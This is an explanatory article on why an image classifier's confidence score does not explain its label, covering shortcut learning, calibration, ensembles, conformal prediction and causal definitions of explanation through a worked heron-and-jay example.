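# Explaining an Image Classifier's Judgement: What Is Needed Beyond Predictive Uncertainty

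## How an image classifier produces a label and a confidence score

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Given a photograph of a bird, it returns a label, such as "heron", and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. People use classifiers to read chest X-rays and sort product photographs.

The confidence score is one form of predictive uncertainty, which is any estimate of how likely a prediction is to be wrong. It helps a user decide when to check a label. But the user can't tell from the score what in the photograph led to the label "heron", or whether that was a good reason for it. This limitation comes from how the program calculates the score.

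### From pixels to a label

The classifier receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes the results on. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, some layers slide small filters across the picture, and pooling layers then keep only the largest value in each small patch. *Iterative Misclassification Error Training (IMET)* (2025) gives a small example in which a 5-by-5 image shrinks to 3-by-3 and then to 2-by-2. The convolutional and pooling layers pick out features such as edges and textures.

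The last feature layer represents the picture as a list of numbers. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) notes that this list has 512 entries in ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network. The network learns these features during training, without anyone specifying what each entry should represent. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) describes such features as implicit, meaning that people can interpret them only indirectly. One entry might be higher for pictures with long necks, another for pictures with reeds, and a third for some mixture that has no name.

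From this list the network computes one raw score per label, the logit. It multiplies each entry by a weight for that label, adds up the products, and adds a constant. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of label j = exp(logit j) / sum of exp(logit k) over all labels k

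*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a picture with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials of these logits are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their sum, about 13.1, gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, here "chicken", and its confidence is that probability, 0.69.

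The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The difference of 1.2 between chicken and cat makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable as cat, since e^1.2 ≈ 3.3. With only two labels, the probabilities depend on a single difference m, the first label's logit minus the second's. This difference equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the first label's probability to the second's, and the first label's probability is 1/(1 + e^-m). That probability is 0.5 when m is 0, and it approaches 1 as m increases but never reaches it.

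These last steps discard much of the information. Many different lists of 512 numbers produce the same three logits, so nobody can work back from the score to the part of the picture that produced it.

### How training creates shortcuts

The weights come from training on labelled examples. For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the picture above shows a chicken, the loss is 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is 2.30, because the network gave "dog" a probability of only 0.10. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the picture shows a chicken, the shift raises the chicken logit and lowers each of the other two in proportion to the probability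 the network gave that label. Training consists of repeating this process over many thousands of pictures.

The loss depends on the picture only through the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, so training strengthens any cue that raises that probability. In a picture of a bird, the cue could be the bird's neck or feathers, or the reeds behind it. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the correct label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct.

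As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would have sorted these pictures correctly: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The network learned to go by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position. The network's design also mattered, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned this particular shortcut.

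Natural photographs offer many similar shortcuts. Cows, for example, mostly stand on grass. The standard test dataset is Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In its training pictures, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026). *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule based only on the background would therefore label 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures correctly.

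Networks trained on these pictures partly do this. With ordinary training, Roder and Schweighofer measured 93.6% accuracy over all test pictures and 74.9% on the worst of the four groups. When they removed the 240 mismatched pictures from training, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst group. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, kept the mismatched pictures and still measured only 32.2% on the worst group. They trained their networks from scratch, whereas Roder and Schweighofer used networks already trained on other images, which probably explains much of the difference.

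Li and colleagues also explain why a few counterexamples have so little effect. Once the network can fit most pictures correctly and confidently from the background alone, the loss on those pictures is close to zero and hardly changes the weights. The mismatched pictures still carry a high loss, but the network can memorise them one by one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation, with networks that often labelled every mismatched training picture correctly but did badly on new ones.

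If water makes a waterbird more likely, an ideal classifier would give the background some weight. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore compared networks with a statistically optimal classifier. They fixed the bird itself as a 99% reliable cue and varied the reliability of the background. The networks relied on the background far more than the optimal classifier did. Hermann and colleagues attributed the excess to availability, which is how easily a network can extract a cue, as opposed to how well the cue predicts the label. Backgrounds are large and colourful, and when the researchers shrank them or removed their colour, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, similarly found that when several cues predicted the label equally well, networks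 relied on the ones that were easier to learn.

### Whether the confidence can be trusted

Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the labels it gives at 90% confidence are right. It is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, because a single label is either right or wrong.

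In principle, the cross-entropy loss favours good calibration. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the example of a blurry photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, where a model that assigns probabilities of exactly 0.6 and 0.4 has the lowest expected loss. But once a network labels every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further just by scaling up all its logits, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1 without changing any label. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that neural networks have tended to be more overconfident than older methods, even though they are more accurate. This matters in medicine, where a clinic may send only low-confidence images to a physician, so that a wrong label given with high confidence is not reviewed.

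Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the image models current at the time were often underconfident. A well-calibrated classifier can also lose its calibration when conditions differ from those it was trained on, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025).

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be overconfident about some images and underconfident about others. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained classifiers to find pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain is associated with the diagnosis but is not a sign of the disease. In the training data, 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain. On a balanced test set, one such classifier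 was overconfident about patients with a drain and underconfident about patients without one. They interpret this as a result of ordinary training, which calibrates confidence for each group to that group's disease rate in the training data. Those rates stop applying when the link between drain and disease changes.

They also tested another network on only the cases where a drain would be misleading, diseased patients without one and healthy patients with one. When a patient from each group was paired, the network gave the diseased patient the higher score only about 23% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without drains raised that to 73%. So the network's features already contained signs of the disease, but the final scoring step gave more weight to the drain. Finding a good cue inside a network therefore doesn't prove that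 a given label was based on it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's prediction may be uncertain because the picture is ambiguous or because the model has not learned enough. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as sensor noise or disagreement among human labellers, and more training examples do not remove it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compares it to measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler and getting a slightly different reading each time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more examples. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on 100 dogs and a single cat, which does passably on dogs but fails on many cats until it is trained on more cat pictures.

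In a bird classifier, fog that hides a bird's neck creates aleatoric uncertainty, and a species missing from the training pictures creates epistemic uncertainty. The distinction depends partly on how one sets up the problem. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something extra can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For the foggy photograph, a recording of the bird's call might do this.

Some researchers doubt that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sound. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two terms are used in machine learning to mean several different things. *Position* (2025) shows that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even in simple cases. One definition measures how much the plausible models disagree, while another measures how many plausible models remain. The distinction is still useful as a rough guide to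 whether a clearer picture or a better-trained network might help. A confidence score alone does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, though some methods try to, for instance by comparing several networks.

### The heron-and-jay classifier

The following classifier is invented, and small enough to check by hand. It sorts photographs into "heron" and "jay" using three cues, each either present (1) or absent (0): a wetland background W, a long neck L and blue plumage B. The log-odds of "heron" over "jay" are

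m = -4 + 6 max(W, L) + B

and the confidence in "heron" is 1/(1 + e^-m). If m is above 0 the classifier outputs "heron". If it is below 0 the output is "jay", with a confidence of 1 minus that figure.

The term max(W, L) equals 1 if the picture has a wetland, a long neck or both, so having both cues adds nothing beyond having one. A long neck is a proper reason to call a bird a heron, since herons have long necks and jays do not. The wetland is a shortcut, perhaps learned because nearly all the herons in the training pictures stood in marshes and nearly all the jays sat in woods. Blue plumage tips the score only slightly toward "heron", because both birds can look blue.

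A jay that has landed beside a marsh has W = 1, L = 0 and B = 1. The larger of W and L is 1, so m = -4 + 6 + 1 = 3. Since e^-3 is about 0.050, the classifier mislabels the jay as "heron" with a confidence of 1/1.050, or about 0.95.

Now take a real heron on dry sand, with W = 0, L = 1 and B = 1. The larger of W and L is again 1, so m is again 3 and the confidence is again 0.95. The more usual pictures of the two birds fill out the table:

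| Picture | W | L | B | m | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay in a wood | 0 | 0 | 1 | -3 | jay, 0.95 | yes |
| Heron in a marsh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | heron, 0.95 | yes |
| Heron on dry sand | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | heron, 0.95 | yes |
| Jay beside a marsh | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | heron, 0.95 | no |

The classifier gives the same report, "heron" with a confidence of 0.95, for the jay beside the marsh and the heron on the sand. It mislabelled the jay because of the marsh, but it labelled the heron correctly and for a good reason, its neck. What would someone who has only the two reports need to find out to tell them apart?

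## What a report of uncertainty tells and leaves out

The classifier labels both the jay beside the marsh and the heron on dry sand "heron" with 0.95 confidence. That figure comes from one pass through one network, so a reasonable first step is to get a better estimate of uncertainty. The usual methods are rescaling the confidence, comparing several networks, and returning a set of possible labels instead of one.

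### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax step. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. After training, engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled pictures that the network did not train on. The division keeps the logits in the same order, so it changes the network's confidence but never the label.

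With two labels, temperature scaling changes the log-odds from m to m/T. Suppose someone tunes T for the heron-and-jay classifier on 99 photographs, of which it labels 95 correctly. The other four are jays beside marshes. Every photograph has m = 3 or m = -3, so every label has a confidence of 0.953, while 96% of the labels are right. The loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, which happens when 3/T = ln(95/4) ≈ 3.17, so T is about 0.95. This raises every confidence to 0.96, including the confidence in the four wrong labels. The classifier is now perfectly calibrated on these photographs, because a confidence of 0.96 means that about 4% of labels should be wrong, and the marsh jays are that 4%. No other temperature would give the jay beside the marsh and the heron on the sand different confidences, because they have the same m and therefore the same m/T.

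The user learns from the rescaled score how often labels with that score are right, on pictures like the ones used for tuning. Researchers usually test this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling cut this error from 4.16% to 1.14% for a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and from 13.60% to 2.91% on the larger Tiny-ImageNet.

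The images used for tuning normally carry one label each, even where people disagree about what they show. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which about 51 people had labelled each image. A temperature tuned on the spread of human answers was 1.26 to 1.32 times as high as one tuned on single labels, so the usual procedure left the networks somewhat surer than people were. For images, the choice of labels changed the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the human ones, by only about 3% at most.

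Pictures that differ from the tuning set are a bigger problem. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, including classifying wildlife photographs, mammograms and chest X-rays, and tested them on pictures from other places, scanners or patient groups. For single networks, temperature scaling worked best on these pictures when the tuning set also included irrelevant photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the original pictures. It then did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted pictures, but adding the textures sometimes made calibration worse on ordinary pictures.

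### Comparing several networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Jain and Bates (2025) describe the standard method in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. Every member has the same design and training data, and only the random choices differ, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with less computation. The user runs the picture through one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and treats the runs as if they came from different networks.

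The extra information lies in how far the members disagree. The standard measure uses entropy, H = -sum of p_k ln p_k, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and ln 2, or 0.69, when two labels have half each. The entropy of the averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, known as the mutual information, counts as epistemic:

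epistemic uncertainty = H(average of the members' probabilities) - average of the members' H

A large value is a sign that more training data might help.

Suppose five copies of the heron-and-jay classifier came out of training with slightly different constants, ranging from -4.2 to -3.8 instead of -4. For the jay beside the marsh, they give m = 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and probabilities of "heron" between 0.943 and 0.961. They give the same figures for the heron on dry sand. The five networks agree because they all learned the same shortcut. Taken literally, their agreement means that nearly all the doubt about the jay lies in the photograph, though a birdwatcher would find nothing ambiguous about it.

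The ensemble would do better if its members had learned different rules. Suppose two of the five ignored the background and relied on the neck, with m = -4 + 6L + B, while the other three kept the original formula. Those two members would give the marsh jay m = -3 and label it "jay". The table compares this ensemble with the original on that photograph.

| Ensemble | Average probability of "heron" | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
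|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five use the marsh | 0.95 | 0.1921 | 0.1916 | 0.0005 |
| Three use the marsh, two only the neck | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

A user of the mixed ensemble would know to distrust the label on the marsh jay and could still trust the label on the sand heron, where all five networks output "heron". But the user would not know that the background had caused the networks to disagree about the marsh jay.

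Random seeds alone seem unlikely to produce such variety when the training pictures reward one easy cue. Jain and Bates show that an ensemble measures how much the result depends on the randomness of training. In their experiments, this randomness accounted for more of the epistemic uncertainty than which examples happened to be in the training set. A shortcut learned in every training run adds to neither part. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) discusses earlier work that divides epistemic uncertainty into variance, the scatter of the networks around their average, and bias, the distance from that average to the truth. Computing the bias requires knowing the right answer, while computing the variance does not. For the marsh jay, the variance is tiny, but the average is 0.95 when it should be near 0.

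Within those limits, ensembles do well in tests. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of just three networks were better calibrated on shifted images than single networks, whichever calibration method they used. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked best. The texture photographs that had helped single networks often made ensembles worse.

The evidence on dropout sampling is more mixed. Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, used it to filter out distorted pictures. They blurred or otherwise distorted a tenth of a set of dog photographs, added pictures of unfamiliar things, and checked whether the distorted ones were rated the most uncertain. Over six kinds of distortion, dropout sampling averaged 79.9 on their measure, against 88.4 for a method based on recognisable visual patterns. The comparison is a little unfair,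 since the second method used a classifier trained to spot distortion.

### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees that, on average, the set contains the right one at least as often as a target the user chooses. The simplest version needs a trained classifier and some labelled pictures that were not used to train it. For each of these pictures, the user computes a misfit score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. With n pictures and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For a new picture, the user rules out every label whose misfit score is above the cut-off, and the set contains the rest.

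Of the 99 photographs in the temperature example, the 95 classified correctly have a misfit score of 0.047 and the four marsh jays have 0.953. With a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score, which is 0.047, so another jay beside a marsh gets a set containing only "heron". The guarantee still holds because about 96% of the sets contain the right label, but it is an average over all pictures, and the set is wrong for every marsh jay. Raising the target to 99% moves the cut-off to 0.953, and then every picture gets the set "heron or jay", even an ordinary jay in a wood.

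The guarantee is a theorem and holds however bad the network is, but it assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the 99. If jays moved into the marshes and came to make up one in five pictures, coverage at the 90% target would fall to 80%.

### Whether uncertainty is itself an explanation

Some researchers hold that an uncertainty estimate already explains a prediction. In *Explainability through uncertainty*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) class uncertainty estimation as a technique of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. They call the explanation local because it concerns one input, and model-specific because it concerns one model. They combine it with rejection, in which the system passes uncertain cases to a human expert and decides the rest itself.

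*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) makes the more modest claim that uncertainty is a different form of transparency from explanation, which gives reasons for a model's behaviour, and that it complements explanation. A doctor given the reasons for a model's diagnosis may still be unable to judge whether the model is wrong or has too little information about this kind of case. A well-calibrated measure of uncertainty can help with that.

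The case for calling uncertainty an explanation is strongest when it explains a decision rather than a label. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer system for which missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability of cancer, the system minimizes expected harm by reporting cancer whenever 100p is greater than 1 - p, or when p is above 1/101 (about 1%). A patient with a 2% chance of cancer would then get the report "cancer", and the probability and the relative harm of the two errors would truthfully and completely explain why.

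Rejection works the same way. If a wrong label costs 20 times as much as an expert's time, the system should send the expert every picture with more than a 1 in 20 chance of error. The score then fully explains why the system sent a particular picture to the expert.

Under that rule, a picture of a heron in a marsh in poor light, with no blue visible, has m = 2 and a confidence of 0.88, so it goes to the expert even though the classifier labelled it correctly. The jay beside the marsh has a stated chance of error of 0.047, just under 1 in 20, so the system accepts the wrong label, "heron", and nobody checks the picture. A confidence above 0.95 explains why the system accepted the label, but not why the label was "heron" rather than "jay". The confidence and the label come out of the same calculation, and neither shows how the marsh affected it.

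So Thuy and Benoit are right about what the system does with a label, but not about the label itself. Bhatt and colleagues use safer wording. They also warn that people misread uncertainty even when it is accurate. They cite a survey in which a fifth of German and American participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk, and a study in which readers of a climate report took "very likely" to mean about 60% when the term stood for over 90%.

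### Catching confident errors

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, aim to catch more of the confident errors that rejection misses. They start with the geometry of the last feature layer, which has 768 entries in their main test network, ViT-B/16. For any given picture, a small change to these features raises the top-class confidence fastest in one direction. Small changes in the 767 independent directions at right angles to it leave the confidence unchanged.

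This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because the argument is first-order, meaning that it covers only very small changes. The special direction also differs from picture to picture, so a larger change in any of the other 767 directions can still alter the confidence. The same argument applies to any smooth single score, including a better one. Shin and Kim conclude from it only that any signal that adds information to the confidence must vary in some direction that the confidence misses. They had to determine by experiment whether such a signal exists and whether it helps to find errors.

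CANARY takes the features of training pictures that the network labelled correctly and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. These directions mostly reflect differences between categories, which the confidence already captures. In the remaining 256 dimensions, CANARY measures the distance from a new picture to the hundredth-nearest training picture of the category that the network assigned to it. A large distance means the picture is unusual for its label, even if the confidence is high. CANARY then converts the distance and the confidence to percentiles and combines them, giving the confidence 70% to 95% of the weight, depending on the network.

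Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 sets of distorted or unusual pictures, 385 conditions in all, and checked how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On their main measure, CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 conditions, and the three losses were within noise. The gains were small. For ViT-B/16, the average chance that a random correct label outranked a random wrong one rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545. For EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence ranked labels less well to begin with, it rose from 0.8318 to 0.8406. Older distance measures, used without the confidence, did worse than confidence alone, and one was no better than guessing on ViT-B/16.

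A crude version of the idea, applied to the invented classifier, counts the cues in which a picture differs from the training herons. Nearly all of those herons stood in marshes and had W = 1, L = 1 and B = 1. The jay beside the marsh differs from them only in the neck, and the heron on dry sand only in the background. Both pictures are equally unusual for herons, so both go to the expert, who catches the wrong label but also reviews a correct one. The distance does not show what was unusual about either picture or what produced its label.

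Shin and Kim also note that CANARY cannot catch an error when the picture's features are typical of the wrong category. For example, if the classifier's last layer recorded only max(W, L) and B, the marsh jay would match the training herons exactly, so its distance would be zero.

### Explaining the doubt itself

Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) observe in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* that the reasoning behind uncertainty estimates generally goes unexplained. A few methods are designed to explain it, and they can be informative when a network's prediction is uncertain.

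Some methods map the regions of an image that cause the uncertainty. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) gives each pixel a share of the prediction's entropy. The method first constructs a reference image, which resembles the original and gets the same label with almost no uncertainty. It then follows a path of intermediate images from the reference to the original and adds up what each pixel contributes to the rise in entropy. In one photograph from a set of cats and dogs, a simpler version of this method marked a leash and a human hand as sources of uncertainty. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) traces the uncertainty of an ensemble back to the pixels in a single backward pass, without constructing any new images.

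Both methods sensibly require the shares to add up to the total uncertainty, but this leaves little to map when a network is confident in a wrong answer. For the jay beside the marsh, the ensemble of five similar networks has 0.0005 of epistemic uncertainty to divide among all the pixels. A map that shows the largest share at full brightness would hide how small the total is. In the method of Perez and colleagues, the reference image for this jay would be classified as "heron" with even more confidence, so the map would compare a wrong prediction with the same prediction made more confidently.

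The total entropy, about 0.19, is no better a guide to what decided the label. Removing the marsh from the picture changes m from 3 to -3 and the label to "jay", but the confidence stays at 0.95 and the entropy stays the same. Scoring the cues by their effect on the uncertainty therefore gives the marsh a zero. Removing the blue plumage instead lowers m to 2, which leaves the label unchanged but raises the entropy to 0.37. An explanation of the uncertainty would include the plumage, which hardly matters here, and leave out the marsh, which decided the label.

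*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) divides the disagreement among networks by label rather than by region. Each label's share is the variance of its probability across the networks, divided by twice its average probability, and the shares add up to roughly the mutual information. This is useful when some confusions are more dangerous than others. Toure and Stephens tested it on photographs of diabetic eye disease, where the system can refer doubtful cases to a doctor. Referring patients by the shares of the serious grades instead of the total disagreement lowered the risk of passing a serious case as safe by 34.7%.

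For the five heron-and-jay networks, the variance is 0.000041, which gives "jay" a share of 0.00043 and "heron" a share of 0.00002. This difference is not information about the bird, because with only two labels the variances are always equal, so the less probable label always gets the larger share.

Roberts and colleagues explain a network's uncertainty through visual patterns that a person can recognise. In their example, a network trained on dog breeds labelled a white wolf "Samoyed", a fluffy white breed. Patterns like a Samoyed's ears, face and legs accounted for the label, while patterns like a wolf's head, fur and legs accounted for the uncertainty. This is about as good as an explanation of uncertainty can get, because it points to the right answer. But the method starts by sorting pictures into a certain and an uncertain group and extracts patterns from each, so it groups confident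 errors with the pictures that the network labelled confidently and correctly.

Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025), in *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, faced the same difficulty with company records. They argue that uncertainty is of limited value unless people understand its basis, so they trained a second model to identify when the first model's bankruptcy predictions were uncertain. Of 250 predictions, 196 were confident and right, 52 were uncertain and wrong, and two were confident and wrong. The second model found a simple rule for the uncertain cases. However, the two confident errors had the same label in its training data as the 196 correct predictions, so it could not learn to distinguish them.

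In *Deliberative Explanations*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2019) list regions of a picture, each with two labels it could support. In a photograph of a Pelagic Cormorant, for instance, one region showed black legs and a fan-shaped tail, which would also fit two species of raven. They find these regions by multiplying a map for each of the two labels by a map of what makes the picture difficult. In the simplest version, difficulty is 1 minus the confidence, so its map fades as the confidence approaches 1. They got more accurate results with a second network, trained alongside the classifier to score difficulty. Such a score could in principle flag a marsh jay, if the training pictures contained enough similar errors.

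A different approach is to look for a change that would remove the doubt. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, search for the smallest realistic change to a picture that makes the network certain. They use a generative model, a second network that turns a short code z into a picture, and look for the code with the lowest value of

H(prediction for the picture made from z) + distance from that picture to the original

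Searching among codes rather than pixels keeps the result realistic, because a search among pixels could settle on meaningless noise that happens to make the network certain. For one ambiguous handwritten digit, CLUE produced the same digit with its lower part corrected. In a user study, such examples helped people predict which new inputs the network would be uncertain about. Iversen and colleagues got better results in most of their tests by having the network output its own variance and applying standard explanation tools to that, though they were predicting quantities rather than labels.

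CLUE can do little to reduce the uncertainty about the jay beside the marsh. The entropy is 0.19, and no change to a single cue lowers it. Removing both the marsh and the blue plumage gives m = -4 and lowers the entropy by 0.10, to 0.09. CLUE would make that change only if the distance penalty were less than 0.05 per altered cue. Otherwise it would return the picture unchanged.

*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE to find several alternative changes, and recommends explaining the uncertainty before the prediction. When the network is confident but wrong, explaining its uncertainty reveals almost nothing. Antorán and colleagues intended CLUE only for cases where the network is uncertain. For confident predictions, they use ordinary feature-importance methods, which score the parts of a picture by their effect on the label.

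## Choosing the question and a definition of explanation

A score for each part of a picture is useful only if the user knows which question it answers. "Why did the classifier output 'heron'?" can have several meanings, and an answer can be true for one meaning but false for another.

### Several questions in one

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on philosophy and psychology and treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. People usually want to know why something happened instead of an alternative they had in mind, which philosophers call the foil. They often leave the foil unsaid, but it can change which answer is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. That explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than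 tea.

Someone looking at the jay beside the marsh might ask at least three things:

- Why "heron" and not "jay"? Because of the marsh. Without it, the output is "jay".
- Why a confidence of 0.95 and not 0.88? Because of the blue plumage. Without it, the output is still "heron", but at 0.88.
- Why does the classifier count a marsh as evidence of a heron at all? Probably because nearly all the herons in its training pictures stood in marshes. Nothing in this photograph can answer that question.

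Miller illustrates a similar mixture with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it refers to its training pictures. The user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. Similarly, the heron-and-jay classifier has no label "egret", so no cue in a picture explains why it did not output "egret".

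*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes up the philosopher Lipton's test for contrastive answers. The answer must cite a causal difference, something that helped to bring about the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. The test is easiest to apply to two pictures. The jay beside the marsh and the jay in the wood are both blue, so the plumage can't explain why only one of them was labelled "heron", but the marsh can. The foil is usually close to the fact, and people are more likely to ask "Why crow rather than magpie?" than "Why crow rather than emu?".

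*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher Ruben's view that older theories of explanation can handle contrastive questions without a separate theory of contrast. Even if Ruben is right, naming the foil is good practice because it shortens the answer and lets the person checking it know which change of label to look for.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relied on, and plausible to the extent that it seems right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their paper is about language software, and one of its examples is a program trained on human-written reasons to explain another model's decisions. Nothing in that training ties the program's reasons to the other model's calculation.

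The danger is the same with pictures. Suppose such a program learned from birdwatchers' notes and had to explain the label "heron" on the marsh jay. It might well produce "long neck, blue-grey plumage", because that is how birdwatchers justify the label. L is 0 in that picture, so a long neck played no part in the label, but a reader without the photograph would probably accept the explanation and trust the wrong label more than before. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

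An explanation can also be faithful and look absurd. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) kept only 5% of the pixels in small photographs from CIFAR-10 and masked the rest. Networks still classified these images very accurately, while people got only 19.2% of them right, compared with roughly 94% of the whole pictures. A faithful explanation of what the networks needed would have looked like scattered dots. A strange explanation is therefore more a reason to doubt the network than to doubt the explanation.

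Nobody can directly check whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. It helps to start with a definition precise enough that an explanation can fail to meet it.

### A causal definition

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply a definition that Halpern developed for explanations in general. It concerns a group of facts, an outcome, and a set K of situations that the person asking wants to consider. For a classifier, each situation is a picture, each fact is the value of a pixel, and the outcome is the label. The facts explain the label if they meet four conditions:

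- Sufficiency. In every situation in K, giving those pixels those values produces the label.
- Necessity. In every situation in K that has both the facts and the label, at least one of the facts is part of a cause. When pixels do not affect one another, a cause is a smallest group of facts whose alteration would change the label.
- Minimality. No smaller part of the group meets the conditions above.
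- Possibility. The facts and the label occur together in at least one situation in K.

In the invented classifier, the cues take the place of pixels. Let K contain the photograph of the marsh jay and every version of it with some cues masked (set to 0). The long neck is already absent, so masking it changes nothing, and K has four members.

| What remains of the marsh jay's picture | m | Output |
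|---|---|---|
| Marsh and blue plumage | 3 | heron, 0.95 |
| Marsh only | 2 | heron, 0.88 |
| Blue plumage only | -3 | jay, 0.95 |
| Neither | -4 | jay, 0.98 |

The marsh meets all the conditions. The classifier always outputs "heron" when the marsh is restored and "jay" when it is removed. The marsh is therefore a sufficient set, meaning a smallest part of the picture that yields the same label when everything else is masked. It is also a necessary set, meaning a smallest part whose masking changes the label. The blue plumage is neither a sufficient set nor a necessary set.

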